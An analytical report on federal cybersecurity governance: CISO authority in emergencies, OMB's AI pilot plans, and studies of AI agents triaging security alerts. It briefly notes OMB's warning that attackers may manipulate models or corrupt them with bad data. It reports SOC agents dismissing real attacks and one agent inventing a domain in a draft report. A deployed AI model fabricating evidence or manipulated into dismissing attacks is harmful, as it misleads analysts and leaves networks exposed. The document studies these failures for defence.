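In an emergency, the CISO has less time to persuade anyone. Suppose analysts notice on a Sunday evening that an administrator's account is copying records from the database behind a system that pays farmers. They think there is a 30 percent chance that an intruder controls the account. Otherwise, a contractor is probably doing unscheduled maintenance. The department must decide whether to take the system offline.

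FISMA requires every agency to have procedures for limiting an incident's damage before it becomes substantial, and plans for keeping its systems working, but it does not specify who makes this decision. Unless the department has settled this in advance, the CISO will want agreement from the CIO, whose authority the CISO is using, and from the senior official responsible for farm payments. Either may want to ask the agency head. The department must also notify CISA and, where appropriate, law enforcement, its inspector general and its lawyers, but FISMA does not require their consent. If the CISO, the CIO, the program official and the agency head each take 20 minutes to reach and brief, the decision takes 80 minutes, during which the intruder, if there is one, keeps administrator control of the system.

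During those 80 minutes an intruder could copy farmers' bank details, redirect payments, or create accounts to get back in later. The department can restore altered payment records from a backup, but it cannot undo the theft of data. If the department shuts down systems that nobody has attacked, payments arrive late, offices fill with callers, and staff spend days checking and restarting the systems.

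As a rough calculation, shutting down is better than waiting when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *S*, where *p* is the probability that the intruder is real, *D* is the extra damage from waiting if it is, and *S* is the harm from a needless shutdown. This is equivalent to *p* being greater than *S* / (*S* + *D*). A CISO who thinks a breach would be nine times as harmful as a needless shutdown should act when the probability is above 10 percent. A program official who thinks the two are equally harmful should wait until it passes 50 percent. At 30 percent they disagree, even though both understand the alert. More analysis might change the probability, but they would still have to decide how to weigh a farmer's stolen bank details against a farmer's late payment.

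A smaller step might settle the argument, such as suspending the one suspicious account or holding outgoing payments while farmers keep using the rest of the system. If that step prevented the same damage but did only a ninth as much harm as a full shutdown, the program official's threshold would also fall to 10 percent, and both officials would act. But an intruder may have a second account that nobody has spotted, in which case the smaller step would prevent much less damage.

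The Department of Agriculture faced this kind of problem in November 2026. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline*, cite an email saying that the department's security operations center "uncovered a security incident." A source told reporters for ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026) that the department's farm production and conservation arm sent a notice on Monday 16 November. The notice said the breach involved mapping, payments and contracting, and that the systems would stay shut down until further notice. Henderson (2026), drawing on NBC News reporting, wrote in *USDA Cyberattack Hits System That Pays Farmers, Officials Say* that the department also reset every database password.

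By Friday the disruption appeared to be in its fifth day. Ryan Marquardt of the Iowa Farmers Union told ABC News that it came at a bad time for farmers, who had crops and animals to sell, loans to repay and annual accounts to finish. He wanted to know what information the intruders might have seen and when farmers could make and receive payments again. The official who spoke to reporters was Richard Fordyce, the under secretary in charge of the farm programs. He said most systems should be back by the end of the day or over the weekend.

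The reports do not identify who ordered the shutdown or how long the decision took. The five days show how harmful a long outage can be, but we cannot tell whether a CISO with more authority would have shortened it or started it sooner.

FinCEN responded to the breach it announced the following week with a partial shutdown that left its filing website running. Banks could manage because FinCEN sets the filing deadlines and can move them, though Otto (2026) noted in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* that late reports can slow the flow of information to investigators. The Department of Agriculture had less flexibility because it cannot extend the date on which a farmer owes money to a seed dealer.

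### Circular A-130

OMB could write clearer rules for CISOs into Circular A-130, the information policy that Duffy wants updated. According to the CIO Council's *OMB Circulars*, a circular gives agencies instructions that OMB expects to last two years or more. OMB published the current version of A-130 on 28 July 2016, a month before GAO's study of CISOs.

Duffy complained that the circular predates the large-scale adoption of AI. According to CyberScoop, he linked the need for an update to protecting sensitive information, securing the public's dealings with agencies, and using AI to find vulnerabilities. In his reported remarks, he does not identify a passage that prevents an agency from doing any of this. In the Federal Register (2016), OMB described its revision of the circular as a shift from treating security as a compliance exercise to managing risk continuously, and predicted that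 it would encourage the "rapid adoption of new technologies." The circular's age is a reason to review it, but does not by itself show that it is holding agencies back.

In January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14144 set the three-year deadline for an update and listed what the new guidance had to cover, including the accountability of agency CISOs for security programs across their whole agencies. President Trump's Executive Order 14306 kept the deadline but removed the list. OMB may still address the role of CISOs, but no order now requires it to.

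OMB has until January 2028 to revise the circular, and no draft or revised version appears to be public as of December 2026. An agency that wants clearer rules before the next large attack may have to write its own.

### How much authority a CISO should have

Speed is the best argument for giving CISOs more authority. Attackers who direct AI agents can act before officials have time to hold a conference call, and the CISO is usually the most senior person who can understand the alert without a briefing. CISOs are also under less pressure to keep a service running. A program official judged on paying farmers on time will tend to hope that a suspicious account belongs to a contractor rather than an attacker.

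However, the CISO does not answer for the farm program. Fordyce had to explain the outage to reporters, and agency heads have to explain outages to Congress. A CISO who is blamed for breaches but not for late payments has an incentive to shut systems down too readily. Program officials may also neglect security if someone else makes the decisions. Congress made them responsible for the systems under their control, and GAO has an open recommendation that OMB hold them to that responsibility and clarify the CISO's role.

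The case for more authority is much stronger in emergencies than in administration. An agency head could let the CISO disconnect any system for up to four hours, for example, without asking anyone, and require the program official's agreement to keep it offline longer. Four hours is enough time to find out whether the contractor was doing maintenance, and most public services can survive an outage of that length. The agency head would have to name in advance the few systems that can't, such as those used in hospitals or air traffic control, and decide what the CISO may do to them instead.

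Budget decisions are rarely urgent, so there is less to gain from letting the CISO make them alone. A CISO with a veto over spending could block a new benefits system without having to find another way to pay people. It would be more sensible to give CISOs the right to send the agency head written objections, with the CIO's reply attached. The agency head could still overrule the CISO, but could not later claim not to have known about the risk.

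## How the AI pilots are chosen and tested

An agency security chief with the authority to buy an AI tool still needs to know whether it works. To find out, Duffy plans to try a small set of uses and extend the successful ones to other agencies, FedScoop reported.

Duffy talked about choosing tasks for AI, such as sorting alerts or examining a suspicious file, rather than products. Starting from a task is sensible because an agency can then try several products on the same work. But the first agency to test a tool may succeed for reasons specific to that agency, such as unusually complete records or a team that has worked with the vendor for years. Duffy would learn more from a second, harder test at an agency with older systems and fewer staff.

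Officials don't appear to have published how they choose the uses, how long a trial lasts or what result would make them drop a tool. The list probably draws on the pilots that, according to CyberScoop, agencies were already running in September 2025. That is an easy way to begin, but agencies are more willing to report their successes than their failures. If five agencies tried a product and only the one that liked it told OMB, the product would look much better than it is.

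Someone also has to record what each agency learned, or the next agency may repeat its mistakes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) urged agencies to collect and apply lessons from buying AI, which suggests that they were not doing so reliably.

### The federal AI sprint

Duffy told the CyberTalks audience that officials had seen "positive progress" from the sprint on general uses of AI led by Barbaccia, then federal CIO. He said they were now turning to uses specific to cybersecurity. His remark is the only public account of the sprint's results. No list of the uses it covered appears to be public, nor do any figures on time saved or errors made.

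Six months earlier, Barbaccia had said in an interview that the administration was "100%" looking to AI to make up for the loss of thousands of employees, as reported in Government Executive's *Trump administration hopes AI can mitigate staffing losses, federal CIO says* (2025). He wasn't describing the sprint, but if the sprint had the same aim, hours saved would be its natural measure of success. In cyber defense that measure is dangerous when used alone, because a tool could save all of the analysts' time by closing every alert unread.

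The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and runs services for other agencies, already operates a shared environment for general AI tools called USAi. According to GSA's *AI in action* (2025), agencies can use it to compare different vendors' products and track how staff use them. This suits a chatbot that drafts letters, but it is probably less useful for a monitoring tool, whose performance depends on the records of the particular network it monitors.

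### The Cyber Strategy for America

The pilots gained formal policy backing on 6 March 2026, when the White House released *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*. The administration promises in the third of the strategy's six pillars to protect federal networks with AI-powered security tools, "deter intrusions at scale" (quoted in Defense One, 2026), and remove barriers that keep the government from buying the best technology.

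AI is one item among several in that pillar. Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, quotes commitments to post-quantum cryptography, to moving systems to the cloud, and to zero-trust architecture, in which a network checks each request instead of trusting anyone already inside. The administration also wants more threat hunting, or searching a network for intruders that no alert has revealed. Under the fifth pillar, on emerging technology, it says it will "swiftly implement" AI tools to detect, divert and deceive attackers, and rapidly adopt AI agents for network defense.

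The strategy contains little on how to do any of this. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine counted three pages of substance, against roughly 34 in President Biden's 2023 strategy (*Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"*, 2026). The White House (2026) said in its announcement that the pillars would guide action and resources through "follow-on policy vehicles". The national cyber director had promised an action plan, but none appeared with the strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). Duffy therefore had the president's backing for AI tools, but no deadline, budget or definition of success.

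Critics doubted that the administration had enough staff to carry out the strategy. A commentary in Lawfare argued that the government couldn't constantly test its networks and hunt for intruders while making deep cuts at CISA. The pilots face the same problem, because experienced analysts must spend time trying out a tool before it saves them any. The Congressional Research Service said that the administration had rescinded some of the Biden administration's efforts toward the same outcomes, and that it was too early to know whether the new efforts would build on them or replace them.

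President Trump gave a firmer instruction in an executive order dated 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the secretary of homeland security 30 days to release directives and guidance through CISA. These were to establish or expand programs that enhance AI-enabled defensive tools and to make it easier for agencies to get such tools, including, where appropriate, frontier models that the director of the National Security Agency had designated for their advanced cyber capabilities.

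The order does not require CISA to compare a tool with existing ones before expanding its use. Duffy had proposed testing tools before expanding their use, but the president ordered expansion within a month, before any pilot results were public. Attackers already use AI, which is a reason not to wait. But if all agencies adopt a tool at once, they can't compare those that have it with those that don't.

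### The White House meeting of 11 March 2026

Five days after the strategy came out, OMB brought federal cybersecurity leaders and technology companies together at the Eisenhower Executive Office Building. The federal CIO's office organized the meeting in coordination with the CISO Council. Officials from that office, the National Security Council, ONCD and the departments of Homeland Security, Justice and State led the discussion. OMB's *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Defense Optimization* (2026) is the fullest public account, but it does not name the companies or the agencies that described their own work.

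After the discussion, the companies demonstrated three kinds of products. Continuous event monitoring tools scan records from an agency's systems for signs of an attack. A second kind helps analysts hunt for hidden intruders and respond to the ones they find. Forensic tools help investigators reconstruct what an intruder did from traces on disks, in memory and in logs. Companies normally choose the examples for their own demonstrations, so officials could learn what the products do at their best but not how often they fail on a real agency's network.

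In the discussion before the demonstrations, staff from a handful of agencies gave examples of AI they already use for defense. Many agencies rely on commercial security products with AI built in. Some use AI to improve tools they developed themselves over a long period for needs specific to their missions.

A commercial feature can reach every agency that owns the product, perhaps through an ordinary update, but the vendor controls the underlying model and may change it after the trial ends. An agency can inspect and adjust a tool it built itself, but other agencies that want to copy the tool may lack the engineers to maintain it or the data it needs. If Duffy's main aim is to scale quickly, commercial products are the easier choice, though agencies would have to retest them after major changes.

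OMB published six takeaways from the meeting. The first was that agencies remain uneven at the basics, such as knowing what equipment they have, controlling who can log in, and configuring systems securely, and that these gaps limit what AI can do for them. For example, an AI tool can't protect a server if nobody knows the server exists. Nick Polk, an OMB official, similarly said in MeriTalk's *OMB says compliance still slows AI cyber deployment* that agencies needed to understand everything an attacker could reach, including outside services and "shadow IT", the systems that staff set up without the IT department's knowledge.

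In the next two takeaways, OMB concluded that AI would not spread through the government if it relied only on pooling data in one place. AI must work across data that agencies own and hold separately, and new tools must work with agencies' old systems and existing security products. A pilot would be easiest to run at an agency with tidy data and modern equipment, but its results would be a poor guide to how AI would perform at other agencies.

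OMB also found that AI is often most effective when it amplifies the skills of human operators, who provide "critical oversight and direction". By October an IT official at the Department of Agriculture was calling it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The speed of attacks is another difficulty. Todd Hemmen, an FBI cyber official, cited figures from the security company Palo Alto Networks at the event MeriTalk covered, saying that the fastest intrusions now go from first access to stolen data in minutes instead of days.

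These remarks are compatible with OMB's view, since oversight can be valuable even when an agency lacks the staff for it. But they do affect how an agency should run a pilot. The agency should test the tool with the number of staff it expects to have later. If it assigns its two best analysts to check everything the tool does, the trial may go well and still reveal nothing about an ordinary night shift with one person on duty.

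In the remaining takeaways, OMB wants agencies to buy tools faster and use quicker routes to an authorization to operate (ATO), while keeping appropriate oversight. An ATO is an official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a system. OMB also warned that AI brings new weaknesses. An attacker may manipulate a model, its accuracy may drift as conditions change, and bad data may corrupt its results. To address these weaknesses, OMB calls for more testing, continuous monitoring and red teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its faults. These checks take time, so a faster approval process will be safer if it limits what a tool can do during the trial.

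OMB said agencies were making "meaningful progress", but gave no figures and did not identify a pilot.

### What agencies report using

The AI inventories that agencies have to publish are one possible place to look for pilots. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses from 56 agencies in the latest inventory, for 2025, up 105 percent from 1,757 in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* puts the 2024 total at roughly 2,133, from 41 agencies, which would make the increase 69 percent. The higher 2024 total may include late submissions. ExecutiveGov also attributes part of the growth to expanded reporting, so the use of AI probably grew more slowly than either percentage.

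CDO Magazine lists cybersecurity monitoring among the common AI applications, alongside document processing, predictive analytics and chatbots. It counts more than 1,800 systems that agencies have deployed or are piloting, about half the total. NASA reported 425 uses and the Department of Veterans Affairs 367. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also found that use was concentrated in a handful of large agencies. Small agencies have the least experience of AI, so they may gain the most if Duffy's pilots spread.

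Coverage of the inventory gives totals but few details about which agency uses which tool to defend its networks, partly because of the reporting rules. OMB explains in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* that it would be impracticable to require a separate entry for every use of AI that relies on an off-the-shelf commercial product. Agencies can consolidate such uses in their reports. An AI feature inside a commercial monitoring product, which is how many agencies get their defensive AI, may therefore have no entry of its own.

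Agencies also sometimes omit AI uses from their inventories. In February 2025, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had initially omitted 66 uses, including a facial recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) mentions that finding in its coverage of the department's 2025 inventory. A year before the inspector general's report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) urged the department to fully implement key practices for using AI responsibly in cybersecurity. The department's record matters to Duffy because CISA is part of the department.

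### Pilots since February 2026

As of early December 2026, neither OMB nor the CISO Council appears to have published a list of the pilots Duffy described or any results from them.

Only one named federal trial of AI for cyber defense has come to light since the speech, and it is at CISA. *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026), citing a July Reuters report, says the agency's Attack Surface Evaluation team was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in the source code of government software. A month earlier, White House officials had been considering whether to have CISA scan agencies' networks with the model, according to *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026). Nobody has said publicly whether the trial is one of the "small set" of uses that Duffy's office was choosing.

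Reuters's sources said Mythos had already found multiple vulnerabilities. That is encouraging, but to judge the model, CISA would also need to know how many of those flaws its older scanning tools would have found and how many reported flaws turned out to be harmless.

Officials have good reason to keep some details private, because an attacker would like to know which product protects which network. They could still publish combined results without naming agencies or products. CISA did something similar in 2024.

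### CISA's 2024 pilot

In late 2023 and early 2024, CISA tested whether products that use AI are better at detecting vulnerabilities than products that don't. President Biden had ordered the trial in Executive Order 14110, and CISA's report went to the White House on 26 July 2024. CISA summarized it in a public fact sheet, *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*.

To finish in time, CISA narrowed the pilot. It chose a task that was part of a service it already provided and whose accuracy it could clearly define and test. It concentrated on newer kinds of AI, such as large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and considered only products available by the end of 2023.

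CISA then tried the tools during security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment. In a controlled environment, testers can plant flaws and count how many a tool misses, but the network is simpler than a real one. Testing on a real network shows how a tool handles old machines and odd configurations, but testers can't calculate what share of the flaws it found because nobody knows the total.

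The results were lukewarm. CISA concluded that AI was best used to supplement existing tools, not replace them. In some cases analysts needed substantial time to learn the new tools, for an improvement that might be negligible. Some tools also behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to troubleshoot.

The finding about performance is now well out of date, because the products CISA tested are three years old and AI has improved a great deal since. The finding about training may have lasted better, because a more capable tool can still be awkward to learn. Outsiders can't weigh either finding precisely, because the fact sheet omits the number of tools and analysts, the detection rates and the cost. A security chief reading it in 2024 would have had reason to be careful but too little information to choose a product.

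Even so, CISA asked a clear question, compared AI with the alternative and published the disappointing result. Duffy's pilots have not yet produced a comparable public result.

### What a pilot has to measure

Suppose an agency's security operations center receives 10,000 alerts a month and its analysts spend an average of six minutes on each, or 1,000 hours in all. The agency wants to try an AI tool that closes the alerts it classifies as harmless and passes the rest to a person.

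Before installing the tool, the agency should record a baseline of how many hours the SOC's analysts work, how quickly they confirm a real attack and how many attacks they miss. Comparing later results with this baseline can mislead, however, because the attacks change too. A tool installed in October 2026 would have faced November's wave of breaches and might have looked worse than the analysts had in September.

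A comparison group deals with this problem. For several weeks, the agency could randomly assign half of the alerts to analysts with the tool and half to analysts working as before, so that both groups face attacks from the same period. The agency would have to keep alerts about the same machine together, because otherwise each group might see only part of an intrusion and fail to recognize it.

Missed attacks are the hardest thing to count, because nobody has noticed them. Suppose the agency later runs the tool on all 10,000 alerts, and it closes 7,000, two of which are real attacks. If staff recheck 300 of the closed alerts at random, they have about an 8 percent chance of finding at least one of the two. To raise that chance to 95 percent, they would have to recheck about 5,400, which would use up most of the time the tool had saved.

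Staging attacks is more efficient. A red team can carry out harmless imitations without warning the analysts, then see which ones the tool passes on to them. If it passes on all of 60 independent attempts, the agency can be 95 percent confident that the tool misses fewer than 5 percent of attacks like those. Real attackers may try something the red team did not think of, so the figure is a best case. Analysts working without the tool should face the same imitations, since people miss attacks too.

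Counting analysts' hours is easier, provided the agency counts all of them. If the tool closes 7,000 alerts, a vendor could claim that it saves 700 hours. But the other 3,000 alerts are likely to be harder, and analysts also have to read the tool's explanation. If each takes eight minutes, they need 400 hours instead of 300. Maintaining the tool and checking its decisions might take another 50 hours. The saving would then be 550 hours a month, and less at first, while the analysts are learning.

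If an hour of an analyst's time costs $80, those 550 hours are worth $44,000. A tool that costs $60,000 a month would then lose the agency $16,000. It might still be worth buying if it caught attacks that analysts miss, or caught attacks hours earlier, but the agency could only make that argument if it had counted missed attacks and measured response times for both groups.

The agency should also decide before the trial what results would justify keeping the tool. Officials who choose the standard afterward can nearly always find one that the tool has met. The second agency needs to use the same measures. If one agency reports hours saved and the next reports attacks caught, Duffy will have two favorable reports but won't be able to tell whether the tool worked as well at the second agency as at the first.

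## How AI is used to detect and investigate attacks

An AI tool can save time or miss an intruder at several points between the first trace of an attack and the agency's response. The products that companies demonstrated to officials in March 2026 work at different points, so a good result for one is weak evidence that the others are effective.

### One alert, from login to lockout

Analysts use the term "impossible traveler" alert for a warning that an account has been used in two places too far apart for one person to have traveled between them in time. For example, someone might log in to an agency employee's account from Kansas City, and forty minutes later someone might log in to it from Lisbon, more than 4,000 miles away.

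The agency's login service records the time, account, device and internet address of each login. It sends these records to a security information and event management system (SIEM), a searchable store of logs from across the network. A rule in the SIEM compares the two logins and raises the alert because nobody could have travelled between the two locations in time.

Generating alarms doesn't require a language model, and people who work in security operations centers (SOCs) have doubts about using one for this. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them at 17 organizations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one said. Another objected that millions of log records a day were too many to feed to a model. A fixed rule takes little computing power and gives the same answer every time, but it catches only what its writer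 anticipated. For example, a rule that flags foreign logins will miss an intruder who first rents a server in Kansas City.

A machine-learning model then scores the alert to set its place in the queue, using facts such as whether the device is new, whether the account has administrator rights, and how analysts closed similar alerts in the past. If employees often trigger this alert by using a private connection that hides their location, the model will learn to score it low, and a real intruder's login will also be placed at the bottom of the queue.

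Software then groups the alert with others that share an account, a machine or an internet address. Here it finds that the account has started forwarding mail to an outside address and has downloaded 900 files. Each of the three alerts is weak evidence alone, but together they look like a theft. Grouping can also link unrelated alerts when a whole office shares one internet address, or split one attack into two minor incidents when an intruder switches accounts.

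According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), language models usually come in after alerts have been filtered, prioritized and grouped, when the remaining limit is how much an analyst can take in. An AI agent reads the incident, runs a search, reads the result and chooses the next search. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built such an agent for the security operations center of a large university. It checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, identifies that device and its owner, and then drafts a report. Analysts had been doing these lookups by copying values between browser tabs.

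A draft can contain invented details. On one ticket, the university's agent listed a suspicious web domain that was in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst found this out only by asking where the domain had come from.

The analyst now decides whether the danger is real, often using knowledge that isn't stored in any system. At the university, the agent's assessment of 40 tickets was uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which looks odd in isolation, but students often set up such tunnels on their own devices.

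If the analyst concludes that an intruder has the account, the SOC contains the intrusion by suspending the account, ending its open sessions, resetting the password and deleting the forwarding rule. Resetting the password alone may leave the intruder connected through an open session. Suspending the wrong account stops an innocent person from working. One security chief whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to help handle impossible traveler alerts.

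### Threat hunting and forensics

A threat hunter starts with a guess instead of an alert. For example, the hunter might suspect that an intruder is using the Windows task scheduler to restart a hidden program every night, then search the whole network for signs of it. A language model helps mainly by translating the hunter's questions from ordinary English into the SIEM's query language.

The interviewees disagreed about how well this works. One security chief praised an assistant built into the SIEM because it required no technical knowledge. Others found that general chatbots often wrote incorrect queries. An incorrect query does little harm if it produces an error message, but one that runs and searches the wrong field will find nothing, and the hunter may conclude that the network is clean. A user with no technical knowledge is the least likely to notice the mistake. Hunters can check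 for it by first running the query on data from an old incident that it should find.

Forensic investigators work backward from a known intrusion. A model can explain an unfamiliar command, merge entries from several logs into one timeline, or summarize what a suspicious program did when investigators ran it on an isolated machine.

Some of those interviewed between January 2025 and April 2026 thought that models could not untangle code that an attacker had deliberately scrambled. Models have improved so quickly that an agency should test this claim before believing it. Models may also write a timeline that hides a gap in the evidence, and better models may still do this. For example, if the logs show a stolen password at noon and data leaving the network at three, a model may write that one intruder did both. Each line of the timeline should therefore cite the original record, particularly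 if the agency will have to tell Congress or a prosecutor what the intruder took.

### Ten real attacks among 10,000 alerts

When real attacks are rare, even an accurate AI tool can produce mostly false alarms. For example, a large department's systems might raise 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. If its AI tool flags 99 percent of the real alerts and 1 percent of the rest, it will flag an average of 9.9 real alerts and 99.9 false ones a day, so only about 9 percent of the flagged alerts will be real.

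Many people would guess 99 percent because they overlook how heavily harmless alerts outnumber real ones, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied the concept to intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that the field still did not clearly understand how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

Catching more attacks hardly changes the share of warnings that are correct. If the tool flagged all 10 real alerts, that share would still be 9 percent. But if it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless alerts, it would flag about 20 alerts a day, and about half of them would be real.

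Without the tool, spending six minutes on each alert would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 analysts on eight-hour shifts. No department has that many, so analysts would leave most alerts unread. If each flagged alert deserves half an hour, the department needs 55 hours of work a day at the 1 percent error rate, or about seven shifts, and 10 hours at 0.1 percent, a little over one shift. Analysts would also find it easier to take their work seriously at the lower rate, since an analyst who sees ten false alarms for every real attack will come to expect a false alarm.

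The tool in this example still misses one real alert every ten days, or about 36 a year. An intrusion often sets off several alerts, so an intruder may still be detected after the tool misses one. But if the tool misses one step of an attack, it may miss the next for the same reason.

The figure of 10 in 10,000 is an assumption, and good measurements are scarce. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a system for sorting alerts, cites industry reports that 40 to 45 percent of alerts are false, and a study of analysts' perceptions that puts the share near 99 percent. A department would have to measure the share of false alerts in its own systems.

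Error rates in published tests can be much higher than 1 percent. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent caught 97.1 percent of real attacks but also flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases, or 27 percent. At those rates, the department would get nearly 2,700 flagged alerts a day, of which about one in 275 would be real. The harmless cases in the test were probably harder to judge than everyday alerts, so the agent might do better in ordinary use. A vendor that advertises only the detection rate leaves out the false-alarm rate, which determines how many analysts the department needs.

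### Why AI agents dismiss real attacks

False alarms waste time, but a wrongly dismissed alert may never get a second look. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI agents make such dismissals. The researchers replayed records of a four-day attack through a working SIEM and gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, to agents of five common designs. Every design dismissed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made a few searches and decided in one pass, did best.

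The agents often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. One design dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, and 30.3 percent when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine.

Agents became less accurate when asked to check their own work. One design changed 95 decisions on review, and 79 of those changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The agents also did not consistently investigate more before dismissing an alert than before passing it to a person.

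Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, to avoid these failures. One AI agent gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion. A second agent sees the evidence but not the reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. A third agent makes the decision or orders more searches. It may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation was thorough enough. AIDA missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts. It did almost as well with a small, freely available model on a subset of the alerts, which suggests that the arrangement of agents mattered more than the model.

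The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers designed AIDA after studying the other agents' mistakes on the same alerts. The attack was also unusually easy to spot with hindsight. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. Flagging every web-server error would have caught 97.8 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA, but in a real agency many such errors are harmless.

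The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how many alerts come from real attacks. AIDA wrongly flagged about 1.2 percent of harmless alerts, close to the rate in the example above. In the test, 95 percent of the alerts it flagged were real, because 18 percent of all alerts came from the attack. If 10 in 10,000 alerts were real, only about 8 percent of its warnings would be correct at the same error rates.

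The study's main tests used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and current models would probably miss fewer attacks. The study is still useful to federal buyers, who can ask a vendor what its product does when a search returns no results, then test the product to check the answer.

### Studies of analysts working with AI

In most SOCs an analyst and an AI tool work on the same alert, so a test of the tool alone leaves out the analyst. The most informative trial of the two together is Microsoft's test of its own product. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, recruited 167 outside security analysts to sort emails that Microsoft employees had reported as phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified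 as malicious at the top of the queue. The remaining 59 got the queue in the same order but did not know that an AI had sorted it.

Bono reports that analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83 percent of that gain came from skipping emails the agent had judged harmless, a saving Bono calculated afterward because analysts in the trial reviewed every email. The 6.5 figure also depends on the agent making no errors, an assumption based on 93 emails, only 11 of them malicious. Microsoft's larger internal samples suggest that the agent finds about 80 percent of malicious emails and that about 80 percent of its malicious verdicts are right. With that accuracy, the gain falls to 5.0 times, or to 3.1 times if malicious emails are also more common, which would still be a large improvement.

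Bono planted mistakes in the agent's verdicts to see whether analysts would notice them. Analysts who saw the agent call malicious emails harmless missed 46 percent of those emails, compared with 17 percent in the control group. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort.

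Bono sees little point in showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared, because they tend to agree with it. But analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught 54 percent of its planted misses, and they would catch none if the SOC hid the cleared emails. Microsoft's customers may reasonably accept that to save time, but an agency that holds background-check records might prefer to pay for the extra hours. The trial can't show which choice is better for a federal SOC, because it covered one task and measured time and errors, not the damage a missed email causes.

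AI also helped in a trial of more complicated investigations. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts who used a product from Dropzone AI finished 45 to 61 percent faster and were 22 to 29 percent more accurate than those without it. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that the 148 participants were randomly assigned to the two groups and each worked through two prepared scenarios. The Cloud Security Alliance published the results jointly with Dropzone AI, which had an obvious interest in them. Both scenarios began with an alert that someone had already escalated, so the trial did not test whether the product can pick a rare attack out of thousands of harmless alerts.

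The university study, funded by the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, provides the best available evidence from live work. Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in the SOC and analyzed 108 real tickets from April to July 2026. Six analysts had chosen to use the agent on these tickets. They reused at least part of the agent's draft in 91 percent of them but kept its verdict in only 67 percent. In seven tickets, the agent labeled the activity malicious and the analyst labeled it benign. The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the agent and the other six matters of judgment.

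The researchers estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30 to 50 percent of their time. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the agent, compared with the 15 minutes that analyst had estimated for a usual ticket by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, longer than that analyst's estimate for a routine ticket but within the range for a complex one. The saving is a rough figure because people are poor judges of how long their work takes and these analysts chose which tickets to give the agent.

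The way the agent presented its evidence strongly affected how much analysts used it. They hardly used it in the first four weeks. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, so that analysts could check its claims quickly. Over the last four weeks of the study, analysts ran 48 percent of the SOC's tickets through the agent. A federal SOC could easily copy this feature. It would be riskier to assume the same time savings, because most of the university's analysts were students working part-time, and nobody independently checked whether their final verdicts were right.

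*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31 percent were about commands, usually what a command did, and 22 percent asked for help with writing. Only 4 percent asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that supported the study along with eSentire, took this as a sign that analysts prefer evidence to answers. But the analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict, because it could not see eSentire's systems and they were not allowed to give it confidential data. The study did not measure whether the answers made analysts faster or more accurate.

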